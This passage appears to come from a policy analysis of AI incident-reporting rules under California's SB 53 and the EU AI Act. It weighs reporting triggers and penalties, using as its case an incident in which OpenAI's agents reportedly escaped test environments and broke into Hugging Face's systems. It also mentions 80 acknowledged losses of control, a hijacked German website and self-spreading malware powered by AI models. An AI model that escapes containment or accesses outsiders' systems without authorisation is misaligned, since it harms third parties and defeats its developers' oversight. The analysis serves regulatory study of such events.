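OpenAI notified the authorities in Europe about the Hugging Face incident, according to GovAI's September 2026 policy brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. The break-in seems to count as a serious cybersecurity breach under the EU's code of practice, which gives signatories five days to report one. If OpenAI learned of its models' role on 16 July, the deadline was 21 July, the day OpenAI told the public.

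By mid-October, the European Commission had asked both OpenAI and Anthropic more broadly how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026). Both companies had disclosed that agents had got out of test environments and hacked other systems. The Commission plans to open formal investigations of both, possibly before the end of the month, according to a Reuters account of a Bloomberg report from 4 December.

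These questions are more about safety and security, which Article 55 also covers, than about the timing of reports. No charge of late reporting has become public in either inquiry, which fits the pattern in European data protection.

A late-reporting charge is still possible. Mission Local reports that in September Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, which the company had not previously disclosed. If the hijacking was a serious incident under Article 55, and OpenAI knew about it without telling the AI Office, the delay could have lasted months. Both conditions are uncertain, and a hijacked website may not be serious enough to qualify.

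The companies may also argue that the Act does not apply. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers say its research exemption covers this kind of testing. At least one of the models in the Hugging Face attack was unreleased. If the exemption covered that model, OpenAI would have had no duty under Article 55 to report what it did, however seriously it affected Hugging Face. That would bring the EU's rules closer to the broad reading of California's evaluation exclusion, and neither would require developers to report incidents that occur when they remove safeguards to test a model's full abilities.

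### Proposals to change the rules

OpenAI itself said on 22 August that SB 53 should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). The company's leaders had opposed SB 1047, the broader bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, believes that SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face incident. That is plausible but not certain, because SB 1047 also would have required developers to report an incident only if it demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm.

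OpenAI has also created its own framework for identifying and disclosing misaligned behaviour, meaning conduct that departs from the company's instructions or goals. Missing a voluntary disclosure deadline in such a framework would carry no statutory penalty by itself. But if a large developer included the deadline in the framework it publishes under SB 53, missing it could violate that law. If the developer advertised the deadline and ignored it, the state could call the promise misleading under the Unfair Competition Law. Companies aware of these risks may prefer vague promises to specific deadlines.

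Newsom responded on 18 September by ordering state agencies to develop AI safety regulations, according to *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (Kuang, 2026). The agencies may be able to improve how they handle reports or add requirements under their existing powers, but changing the four categories in SB 53 would require amending the statute.

In November, the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, published advice on implementing SB 53. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) says the law should generate evidence about AI risks to better inform later policies. It concludes that California will need to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and it lists the handling of incident information among the early choices that will shape how the law works. The law has done badly by that measure so far, since the state learned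 about the year's best-known AI incident from company announcements. One of the writers has since joined Cal OES, so the advice may have some influence there.

GovAI recommends that mandatory reports cover near misses and anything models do during training, evaluation and internal use. It would also require independent investigations of serious events and more reliable ways to tell whose agent was responsible.

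Two of its other recommendations would directly affect late-reporting cases. Developers would have to preserve specified data, which would help an authority prove when the reporting period started. Governments would try out safe harbours for companies that report early and candidly. These would encourage disclosure, but authorities would give up some cases they could otherwise have won, a trade-off similar to the one Kaplow and Shavell's model supports.

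Arnold and Llerena also want a wider trigger, one that doesn't depend entirely on "loss of control" or "deception", because both are hard to prove. They would have a regulator with the power to write rules define reportable events and revise the list as people learned which ones mattered. They also favour periodic reports about models that developers use only internally.

### Would wider triggers make lateness the usual charge?

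The answer depends on which wider trigger a legislature chooses. The table applies four versions to the Hugging Face break-in. The last is a hypothetical rule modelled on NHTSA's crash order, which requires a report whether or not the automated system was at fault.

| Trigger | Reportable? | What the company could still dispute |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53's present categories | Doubtful | Deception, the purpose of the evaluation, the increase in catastrophic risk |
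| Any loss of control | Very likely | Whether the developer had really lost control |
| Any near miss | Likely | Whether the event could have caused serious harm |
| Any unauthorised access by a model to an outsider's system | Yes | Whether the access was authorised, and when the developer learned of it |

The near-miss version is harder to apply than it looks. Wei and Heim warn that their own definition of an incident, which includes near misses, is not ready for use as a legal rule. An authority applying it would have to show what might have happened, and experts could dispute that, which is a problem a reporting duty is supposed to avoid. The hypothetical rule in the last row requires much less judgment.

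A simple reporting trigger could make large penalties possible. If all 80 of the losses of control that OpenAI has acknowledged had been reportable and the company had reported none of them, the maximum penalty under SB 53 would be $80 million, more than the $70 million Honda paid for its missing reports. Under New York's scale, the maximum would be $238 million if each incident after the first counted as a later violation. The Unfair Competition Law would allow $400,000 for the same 80 incidents. For a prosecutor who counted each incident separately, late reporting would for the first time be the charge with the largest possible penalty.

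But a simpler duty is also easier to obey. A large developer would have little reason to risk $80 million when it could file 80 short, confidential forms, and reporting would probably become routine, as it has for drug companies. The remaining violations would mostly come from clerical errors or from incidents that a company noticed late, and the late cases would raise the same argument over what "discovering" means. OpenAI says it did not know that its agents had escaped until Hugging Face told it, and even the widest trigger would not have produced a report before then unless the law also required adequate monitoring.

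Periodic reports would avoid part of that argument. If a developer had to list every loss of control at the end of each quarter, the due date would be clear. An authority that found an omission could then bring a case like the one against Honda without having to establish exactly when somebody at the company first understood what had happened. It would still need to show that the company knew about the incident by the end of the quarter.

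In a serious case, prosecutors would probably still use broader laws too. Bonta wants to change how OpenAI tests its models, and a penalty for a late report cannot do that. A reporting violation would strengthen the suit by showing that the company had concealed a danger, but the main accusations would still be the danger itself and the misleading promises. A wider reporting trigger therefore seems most likely to make lateness the usual charge when an incident hurts nobody, and an additional charge when it hurts someone.

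Earlier reports could even produce more harm-based cases. If OpenAI had noticed and reported the first escapes in June, Cal OES could have passed the information to the Attorney General, who might have gone to court before the attack on Hugging Face.

Even a wider trigger would also leave out companies and people who do not train frontier models. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, point out that hundreds of thousands of AI agent tools were in use by early 2026, and that researchers at the University of Toronto have shown that publicly available models can power self-spreading malicious software. Someone who runs such a model on their own computer has no reporting duty under SB 53. If the model's developer never learns of an attack, the developer's deadline never starts.
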